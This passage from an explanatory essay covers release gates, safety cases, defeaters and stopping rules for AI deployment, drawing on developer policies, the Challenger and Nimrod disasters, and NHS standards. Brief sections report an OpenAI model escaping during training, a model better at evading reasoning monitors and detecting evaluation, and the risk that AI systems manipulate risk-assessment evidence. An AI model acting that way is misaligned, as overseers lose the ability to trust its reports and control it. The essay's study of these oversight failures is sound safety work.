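On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. Internal experts draft the company's risk reports, and other staff criticise them before the chief executive and the officer decide. The board and the trust then receive that criticism along with the decision. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the two decision-makers disagree. A board can normally overrule a chief executive regardless of the safety policy, but reversing a decision it learns about only after executives have made it is harder than withholding approval.

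Anthropic publishes its risk report every three to six months, and the report need not coincide with a release, so it isn't really a gate in Cooper's sense. A particular launch depends on the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If the tester worked there, she would do better to get her warning to the officer before the launch than to have it appear in a report two months later.

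Staff and outsiders can look for mistakes in these reports. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and since April the trust has been able to request an outside review. Anthropic sends outside reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, usually after the executives have decided, and asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

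According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Under the current version, firm commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing, though the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

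At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards. It can find the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find them insufficient and recommend different conditions or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's framework, the group should keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can make it without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say on the group's own decisions.

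Short terms and a rotating chair might help with the problem Boulding and colleagues found, since new members have fewer past approvals to defend. But a member who wants another term needs the approval of the executives whose launches the group reviews. The board's safety committee can look into decisions and the board can reverse them, but no one below the chief executive can stop a rollout.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 leaves this arrangement in place. For details of who approves a deployment, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive decides. The May framework explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and OpenAI (2026) presented it as a companion to the Preparedness Framework, which remained the foundation. Under the May framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless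 it adds enough protection. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. In August, OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its models were approaching or reaching the critical capability levels described in that document. In November, the company was still assessing new models against those levels.

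Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that had reached a critical capability level could become generally available only after a corporate governance body had found its safety case adequate. Google gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies. This power is closer to a veto than anything OpenAI's advisers have, though how much closer depends on who sits on the council. The framework's reference to "appropriate" bodies also leaves employees unsure whom to write to.

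None of these gates was built for the invented tester's warning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals only with vast harm, such as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's policy is about catastrophic risk. A warning about bad advice on tablets would instead go through the ordinary product launch process. Companies publish much less about who can stop a launch there. Most warnings from staff probably concern smaller harms like this, so a company needs a gate for them as well.

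### The gate before internal use

Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research argued in 2025 that companies and governments had concentrated on external release and largely neglected internal use. They proposed that a company test a model before its own staff can use it, set rules for who may use it and for what, and have a technical team and a separate oversight board supervise that use. Without such a gate, there is no date on which anyone must consider an employee's concern about an internal system, because the company does not see internal use as a launch.

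The developers have partly closed this gap. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially increase what AI can do. Before large-scale internal deployment of a model with "High" cyber capability, the company must also protect against misbehaviour by the model itself. The May 2026 framework covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

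A rule about large-scale use would not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, because the OpenAI agents involved were in training and evaluation. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to the company underestimating the model, citing OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A company decides how much protection a model needs by estimating what it can do, but it has to run the model to make that estimate. It would be safer to put the gate at the point when a model first gets tools or a network connection, and to assume there that the estimate is too low.

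OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, described stronger security for the company's research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin reports that the new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI requires it during reinforcement learning (training by reward) for all models at least as capable as one called Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that by November the company was using GPT-6.2 Astra internally under controls similar to those for outside users.

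Anthropic seems to have made its 24-hour review of February 2026 a regular step, since its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on a review process before internal deployment. Its policy doesn't require outside scrutiny at that point. Besides the analysis due within 30 days, the company must discuss in its next risk report how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Having to explain themselves later may make executives more careful, but it doesn't give a worried employee a way to stop the rollout when the decision is made.

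### Gates for a deployer

A deployer can't run a developer's tests, but it does control where people use the tool, what the tool may do and who checks its output, so its gates should cover those. For example, under DCB0160, a national standard in England's health service, a health organisation that introduces new software into care appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. Staff list the ways the software could harm patients and rate each hazard from 1 to 5 by combining its severity with its likelihood. Hazards with the lowest ratings need no further action, those in the middle are tolerable only if reducing them further is impractical, and the organisation can't accept any rated 5. The officer reviews this work, and top management authorises the deployment.

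In the hospital that bought a tool for spotting patients who are getting worse, the first gate would come between the silent trial and use on a ward. The officer would ask which patients the tool missed and whether nurses would still do their own scoring rounds. Letting the tool page the night doctor needs a separate gate because it creates new hazards, such as the doctor learning to ignore the pages. A vendor update that changes which patients the tool flags also needs a gate. A tool that only suggests wording for appointment letters could go through with one signature. Without tiers like these, a monthly committee would spend its time reviewing low-risk tools, and staff would learn to avoid the committee.

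The standard was written for conventional software, and its ratings are only as reliable as the likelihood estimates behind them. A hospital that has just bought an AI tool has little to base those estimates on. The standard does put a named clinician in the process, so a nurse who notices a missed patient has an obvious person to tell. The developers' frameworks offer little comparable for everyday harms.

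### When a release goes round the gate

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with some users in India, without approval from the Deployment Safety Board that it and OpenAI had set up to review such models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in Kevin Roose's New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had run small trials mixing in results from an early version of the model, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, though the board approved them later.

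So the central fact is no longer in dispute. Kokotajlo also said that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests, but the evidence for this is weaker because he was repeating what he had heard. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that the independent members of OpenAI's own board heard about the lapse from an employee in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

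The joint board could evidently say no, but Microsoft's engineers could start the test without asking it. Such a gate depends on everyone remembering to stop. A company can enforce the gate by having the release system block a model from reaching users until the gatekeepers have recorded their approval. Engineers will need a way to bypass the block in emergencies, and each bypass should notify the gatekeepers at once. Approval after the event is a poor substitute, partly because the reviewers are then judging something that has already happened without an obvious disaster.

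A gate can be bypassed by accident. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers, automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors rather than Anthropic had vetted them. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and had also switched off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

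These figures describe exposure, and don't show that any contractor got dangerous help. But for most of a year, one route into the models lacked the safeguards that justified the release. The people who approve a release should ask for a list of every route into the model, with a test of the safeguards on each one. The contractors' platform might have been on such a list. A contractor who noticed that nothing was ever blocked could also have reported it, but only if someone had told contractors to expect filters.

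### A warning after the gate

One weakness of gates is that people notice problems between them. Suppose the company approves the assistant for 25 per cent on Wednesday morning and the tester sends her transcripts that afternoon. The next gate, for general release, is two weeks away. The product manager can truthfully reply that the version has passed its review and that her evidence will be on the agenda next time. Until then, the earlier approval will tend to make her colleagues treat the question of safety as closed.

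An approval can avoid this if it states what would end it. OpenAI does part of this under its May 2026 framework by documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the assistant, the gatekeepers might write that they approve the rollout to 25 per cent because testers found no harmful medical advice in 500 long conversations. The tester's nine transcripts would then contradict a stated reason for the approval, and she could ask the gatekeepers to reconsider that day. If the approval said only "all tests passed", she would have to argue that the tests were the wrong ones, which would take much longer.

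Reopening a gate also requires people who can meet quickly. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for the Safety Advisory Group when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, and the group's chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership. A smaller company could name two gatekeepers to be on call during a rollout. Without repeating the whole review, they would decide whether the new information might undermine the reasons for the approval and, if so, whether to hold the release at its current stage until the full group meets.

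Some warnings will be false alarms. If any message from anyone reopened the gate, a large rollout would never finish, and the gatekeepers would start to approve without thinking. Fewer warnings would reopen it if each had to contradict a written reason for the approval or describe a serious harm nobody considered. Some mistaken warnings would still get through, and each would take up a few hours.

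### Time to check

A gate also fails if the people who must approve a rollout have no time to examine it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a timetable for one outside review. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, received access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. It received updated versions, set up as OpenAI planned to launch them, on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

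The review led OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio had tested an early version with the outer layer of biological safeguards turned off, to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help in evading the screening of biological orders. It rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on that test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably have been protected anyway, but one of the two layers had been much weaker than in earlier models. If SecureBio had received access only on 6 November, there would have been eleven days to find the weakness, fix it and test the fix. The final report came four days before the launch, which left enough time to read it but not to do much about any serious new problem it described.

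Hurried schedules can also damage the checks themselves. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it finished one round three days late and said the extra time let its teams do better work. Even so, some tests in that round lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This relaxed a rule it had broken, but the reason was good, because a rushed test tends to miss abilities and so makes a model look safer than it is.

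When a team ships changes faster than its reviewers can check them, it accumulates review debt, meaning changes in use that nobody has properly examined. If a team ships five changes a week and its reviewers can handle three, twenty are unexamined after ten weeks. Those twenty form 190 pairs that might interact badly, and the GPT-4o update showed that changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. As the debt grows, a tester who senses that something is off will have more trouble saying which change caused it, which makes it easier for a manager to call the warning vague.

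OpenAI cited its more frequent releases as a reason for relying more on automated tests, with occasional deeper investigations. Automated tests save time, and the debt would be worse without them, but they check only for problems that someone has already thought of. Newer models may also be harder to test. According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's findings, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Using AI to do the checking is also a problem because, as Anthropic says in its recommendations for the industry, once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people have to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

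A developer could make the pressure visible by publishing, with each release, how long the version took to build and how long reviewers had to check it. Review time should count from the day reviewers received the version that users would get. Otherwise, a company could hand over an early draft and claim months of review. Counted this way, SecureBio had at most eleven days with GPT-6.2 Astra. A single figure like this means little, because a minor update needs less checking than a new model, and it doesn't show whether anyone would have listened to a reviewer who objected. The trend would be more informative. If build time and review time both halve over a year, either the checks have become twice as efficient or the company is checking less, and its board can ask which.

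## Safety cases and the burden of proof

A gatekeeper with enough time still needs to know what would justify a decision. She could let the assistant expand to 25 per cent of users unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or keep it at 5 per cent unless someone shows that it is safe enough. On the first day after a warning, usually nobody can show either, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof.

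A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and others adopted them later.

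### A small safety case for the assistant

A safety case has a top claim, divided into sub-claims narrow enough to test. Each sub-claim has evidence and an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. The case also lists its assumptions and the conditions of use under which it applies.

For the invented assistant, the top claim might be that expanding the new version to 25 per cent of users for two weeks will not expose them to an unacceptable risk of harm from its medical advice. The conditions of use might be that the users are adults, the conversations are in text, and monitoring stays on. Five sub-claims could support the top claim:

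| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company knows the main ways in which the advice could hurt someone. | Two doctors reviewed past complaints and drew up a list. | New harms will resemble old ones. |
| 2. In long conversations, the assistant does not encourage people to stop prescribed medicines or put off seeing a doctor. | Doctors found no harmful advice in 500 long test conversations. | Scripted users behave like real ones. |
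| 3. The assistant sends people with emergency symptoms to urgent care. | It did so in 200 scripted emergencies. | People describe their symptoms clearly. |
| 4. Monitoring will reveal harmful advice within a day. | The monitor caught 49 of 50 bad conversations that staff had planted. | Real cases look like the planted ones. |
| 5. Staff can return everyone to the old version within an hour. | Engineers rehearsed it last Friday. | The old version stays ready to run. |

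The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template for giving evidence that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack without explaining why that evidence is enough. For sub-claim 2, the argument would be that the 500 conversations covered the common medicines, the scripted users behaved realistically, and the doctors would have recognised bad advice. Someone who doubts the sub-claim can then check each step.

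Writing the argument down also shows how much the evidence can support. If 500 independent tests turn up no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 100,000 long medical conversations a day, that rate would mean up to about 600 failures daily. So the test results and the tester's nine transcripts could both be accurate.

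### The tester's report as a defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. The claim might still be true, but measuring the wind near the ground is no longer enough to show that it is.

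The tester's report undermines sub-claim 2 in two ways. Her transcripts are counterexamples, since the assistant did encourage people to stop their medicines. They may also show what was wrong with the tests. The scripted users may have asked outright whether they should stop taking a tablet, and the assistant correctly told them to ask their doctor. In her transcripts, people complain about side effects for an hour and the assistant gradually comes to agree with them. If so, the assumption that scripted users behave like real ones looks doubtful, and running the same 500 tests again would not help.

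The company could answer her concern in several ways. Doctors might read the transcripts and conclude that the advice was sound. Engineers might write a few hundred new conversations in the same pattern and find that the behaviour is extremely rare, or fix the behaviour and test the fix on those conversations. The company could also narrow the conditions of use, for example by having the assistant refer people to a pharmacist when a conversation about medicines runs long.

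The evidence needed to answer her also depends on the wording of the top claim. If the claim is that the new version is no worse than the old one, it would be enough to show that the old version gives the same advice just as often. That finding would not be enough to support a claim that the risk is acceptable.

### How far one doubt lowers confidence

Suppose the gatekeepers are 98 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims and treat them as independent, so that learning that one was false would not change their confidence in the others. Their confidence that all five are true is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. After reading the transcripts, they lower their confidence in sub-claim 2 to 0.70, which reduces the overall figure to 0.98⁴ × 0.70, or about 0.65. The chance that at least one sub-claim is false has risen from roughly one in ten to more than one in three. Better evidence for the other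 four could raise the overall figure to at most 0.70.

Multiplying gives only a rough estimate, because the claims in a real case are usually linked. If the warning affects only sub-claim 2, the links make little difference, because the result must be between 0.62, if no two of the five sub-claims can be false together, and 0.70, if the other four can be false only when sub-claim 2 is.

The links between claims matter more when one flaw affects two of them. Perhaps the engineers tuned the monitor on the same scripted conversations, so it misses the same gradual drift. The gatekeepers would then lower sub-claim 4 to 0.70 as well, and multiplying the probabilities would give 0.46. But if the two sub-claims are true or false together because of a single flaw, multiplying counts it twice, and the right figure is about 0.66.

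The result is also not the probability that nobody gets hurt, since a sub-claim can be false without anyone coming to harm. The inputs are judgments, and a team that wants to launch can always enter 0.99. Gohar and colleagues warn that poorly documented defeaters can let people game an audit and project false confidence. The calculation is useful for seeing how much depends on one doubtful claim, but it would be a mistake to let the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 decide whether to launch.

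### When an unanswered defeater should cause a hold

The case for halting on a warning can be put as a short argument:

1. A rollout may proceed only while a safety case for it stands.
2. A safety case does not stand while a defeater to it is unanswered.
3. So when someone raises a defeater, the rollout holds until someone answers it.

An organisation has to choose to adopt the first premise, and few AI developers have done so in general. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends it for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task. The project would need an affirmative safety case at each checkpoint before moving to the next stage.

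Holding back a new version isn't automatically safe. If it also fixes a fault that made the old version miss signs of a stroke, keeping most users on the old version will hurt some of them. The company should therefore ask whether the old version has a sound safety case too. If neither version has one, the gatekeepers have to choose the less dangerous version and write down why. This exception doesn't cover an ordinary update whose main benefit is that people like it more.

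The second premise is too strong. Any long safety case leaves some doubts unresolved, and a company that waited to resolve them all would never release anything. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, allows for this. Its users set out the positive case, look for reasons it might be wrong, and then assess the remaining risk. They can therefore answer a defeater by accepting that it is correct but arguing that it doesn't matter much. If the tester had reported that the assistant sometimes misspells the names of medicines, the company could reasonably continue the rollout while it investigated.

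A better version of the premise covers only defeaters that would be serious if correct. The gatekeepers can ask whether they would still expand the release if the tester were right. If they wouldn't, they need an answer to her warning before nine o'clock. They can apply this test on Tuesday afternoon because it doesn't require them to know yet whether she is right.

Anyone can keep raising doubts indefinitely. A rival team could delay a launch for months this way, and an anxious employee could do the same in good faith. Defeaters should therefore have to meet a standard before they are considered. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who raised it, which version it concerns, the reasoning and assumptions behind it, how severe the harm could be and where it applies. They want a clear rationale partly to prevent frivolous challenges.

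Requiring a tester to provide all 16 would amount to asking her for proof. A company could instead ask for four: the version, the behaviour, the claim it undermines and how bad the harm could be. Her message and its nine transcripts provide all or nearly all of these, and the investigators can fill in the rest. A message that the assistant "might be dangerous in ways we haven't thought of" doesn't provide enough, but somebody should still ask its author what prompted it.

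The company should also have a time limit for answering the doubt. If it hasn't answered within, say, 24 hours, the question should go to someone more senior while the release stays on hold. If the hold expired instead, a manager could get the release through by waiting. Once the company has answered, the person who raised the doubt should need new evidence to reopen it. If most of the admitted defeaters turn out to have no substance, the standard for admitting them is too loose and the company should tighten it.

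Launch teams may respond by writing claims too vague to contradict, such as that the assistant is "appropriately safe". Gohar and colleagues cite Rushby's view that nobody can falsify a challenge that has no defined scope. The same is true of a claim, so gatekeepers should send back any safety case that no transcript could count against.

### The Challenger teleconference

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best-known example of people reversing this burden under pressure. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the evening before the launch from participants' testimony.

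On 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments, and cold rubber is stiffer and moves into place more slowly. The engineer Roger Boisjoly compared this to shoving a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The coldest earlier launch was at 53 degrees (12 °C), and after that flight the engineers had found black soot beyond the first seal.

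That evening they held a teleconference with NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53 degrees, because the company had no flight experience below that. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern and he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. Someone else pointed out that a launch at 75 degrees had also left soot, which made temperature look less important. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

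Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

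Lund later told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly said this was the opposite of a normal readiness review. NASA's written procedure put the burden on those who wanted to fly, since contractors had to certify that their hardware was ready. The burden shifted during a conversation, and Lund said he didn't notice until days later.

The engineers couldn't have met the new standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had not failed, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager on the programme, said in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that the engineers were saying the risk had gone up significantly, and NASA wanted them to show that the seals would fail.

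The engineers' evidence was strong as a defeater, though. Launches at 53 degrees and above gave little support to a claim about 26 degrees, and the engineers could point this out without a failure rate. The managers' counterargument was that O-rings in Thiokol's tests had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out. But those tests showed how much damage a seal could survive, and Boisjoly was worried about how quickly a cold seal would move. If the burden of proof had stayed with the managers, where it belonged, they would have had to show that their tests covered his worry, and they probably couldn't have done that overnight.

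Besides the reversed burden, another failure was that the officials who made the final decision didn't know Thiokol had first recommended against launching. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. NASA later adopted formal procedures for dissent.

### A safety case that nobody read

Requiring a safety case is not enough by itself. On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most probably started when leaking or overflowing fuel reached a very hot air duct. The Nimrod already had a safety case, finished the year before, but *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

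BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had done the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. It left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft had both labels. BAE's staff did not disclose how much was unfinished when they handed the work over. The Ministry of Defence's project team then rated that hazard "Tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without having read any of its reports. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

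The burden of proof was formally in the right place, and the record listed the fatal hazard as unresolved, but no rule blocked the signature while an item of that severity was open. There was also a warning in November 2004, when a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a wake-up call.

The people best placed to spot the problem had no part in the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that very few of the staff at the Nimrod's home base even knew it existed. An inquiry into an earlier rail crash at Ladbroke Grove had heard a similar complaint, that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice. Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, which lists common traps, including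 having people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its own cases, keep them short, give front-line crews and maintainers a major role, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry and other authorities have since reviewed and rejected risk cases. The name probably matters less than who can read the document, because a tester who has never seen the assistant's safety case can't point out that her transcripts contradict its second sub-claim.

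### Safety cases for AI models

Two papers introduced safety cases to developers of the most advanced AI in 2024. Clymer and colleagues described a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues noted that it was largely unclear what such a case would look like for frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute began a research programme on the question that year. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a case that relies on controls around a model that might misbehave.

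Feakins and colleagues, who come from traditional safety engineering, think this work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. Clymer and colleagues tie a case to a "deployment window" and concentrate on the decision to release. In other industries, engineers begin the case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. The safety of an aircraft engine depends on engineers' decisions throughout development as well as on passing its tests. If an AI company starts writing the case only when the model is finished, a researcher who notices something odd during training has no case in which to record her doubt. By the time one exists, changing the model is much more expensive.

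Other critics doubt that safety cases help at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. He has a point, since a team that has to defend the claim that its model is safe will tend to look for evidence that supports it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. In practice, that depends on whether anyone looks for defeaters and whether the company rewards them for finding one.

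In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) considered a fictional deployer, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the software. They examined the danger that the agent might scheme, secretly pursuing its own aims. They started from a partial safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. They found that customers would benefit from safety cases like this for the models they buy, but that developers do not currently make them available. A company in RobotCorp's position therefore has to argue that its product is safe without the developer's safety case for the model.

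Their example also shows why a safety case needs updating after release. They raise three challenges to a claim about taking the agent out of service: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the model's capabilities during the period the claim covers, and code that has already gone into shipped products. The shipped code would be a problem even if the company could reliably shut the agent off. Gohar and colleagues add that systems which monitor a product and prompt updates to its safety case respond only to triggers specified in advance, so people who notice other problems are still useful, however good the monitoring.

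Barrett and colleagues are also worried that companies will use AI to write safety cases that read well but that no human understands. They propose a statement in which the decision-maker claims to understand the decision well enough to make it. She supports this claim by showing that she can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. She also lists what she doesn't understand. Under this method, unease is a way to discover defeaters. The method would have suited the GPT-4o testers who said the model felt slightly off. Their unease was a good reason to ask which test would have detected a change in personality, though it was not yet a defeater.

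Earlier versions of Anthropic's scaling policy specified the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models, and writes instead that a developer should make "a strong argument" that a particular danger is under control. For AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets, for example, the developer should argue that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

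The phrase "strong argument" appears mainly in recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The requirement becomes binding if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong arguments, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall risk reduction.

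The policy also doesn't define "strong", and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Its preferred solution is for third parties to judge the arguments. When an argument replaces a list of controls, an employee with a warning can also no longer just point out that a promised safeguard is missing.

### Clinical safety cases in the NHS

England's health service shows how a deployer can run safety cases as routine work. The standard DCB0129 is mandatory for companies that make software, and DCB0160 is mandatory for hospitals and other organisations that introduce it. The health service introduced both standards in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

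The manufacturer and the hospital each have to assess the risks. The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer and produces a risk management plan, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, requires these documents to be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed assessment. The log must record how each hazard was detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored, with version control or timestamps so that others can track the changes. The hospital then does its own assessment under a named officer of its own.

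Suppose the vendor of the tool that spots patients who are getting worse has logged the hazard that it will miss someone, with the mitigation that nurses keep doing their own scoring rounds. A nurse reports that the tool has missed three patients of the same kind, and mentions that her ward stopped the rounds in the spring. Her report undermines both the claim about the tool's accuracy and the assumption that made its errors tolerable. She doesn't have to prove that the tool is unsafe. The officer can reopen the hazard entry the same day and tell the vendor, whose own safety case relies on those rounds.

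The arrangement depends on the hospital keeping the log up to date. The standards are also becoming outdated, and NHS England was reviewing both in 2026. Its consultation closed on 11 September. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that one reason for the review is a move away from "waterfall" development, in which a team finishes each phase before starting the next. A vendor that updates an AI model every month doesn't work in such phases, and a safety case for last month's version may not describe the one on the ward. SCSC, a club for safety engineers, lists AI among the advances that the revised standards should reflect.

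### Evidence that safety cases reduce harm

The evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weaker than their long history suggests. As Feakins and colleagues point out, the 2024 papers justified using them for AI by noting that safety-critical industries already did. Their use in those industries shows that many engineers and regulators find them worthwhile, but not how many accidents they prevented, because industries tend to adopt them along with other reforms. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, for example, Britain introduced safety cases offshore and also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator.

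Haddon-Cave's finding on the Nimrod is more direct. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. This is plausible, since the hazard was already in the log, but it is one investigator's judgment about one accident, made with hindsight. In a 2017 speech, he listed a dozen ways military safety cases had gone wrong, but still called safety cases "invaluable".

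Most of what exists for AI so far is worked examples. Barrett and colleagues tried their method on two scenarios and devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but did not give the tests to anyone. Gohar and colleagues demonstrated their cards on two case studies and left user studies for later. These examples show that people can write such documents. Writing them may also improve the design, as Barrett and colleagues report from their own trial.

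The NHS's timestamped hazard logs might provide better evidence. Researchers could count how often hazards reported by staff after a system went live led hospitals to restrict it or switch it off, and measure how long that took. They could then check whether hospitals that responded faster had fewer patients harmed by the same fault.

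## Stopping rules fixed before a rollout

Even with a safety case, the gatekeepers must still judge, when a warning arrives, how much doubt is too much. By then the launch date may be public, and some of them will have argued for the release. With a stopping rule, a condition fixed before the rollout that requires a halt if it is met, they can make part of that judgement earlier and more calmly. For example, a week before launching the invented assistant, the company could have written that it would halt the release if doctors found harmful medical advice in six or more of 1,000 conversations.

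### Why people continue a failing launch

The main reason for deciding in advance is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action after choosing it. In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play the financial officer of a company with falling income. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would receive an extra $10 million, and the others learned that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, with the chosen division doing either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division themselves and watched it fail gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million.

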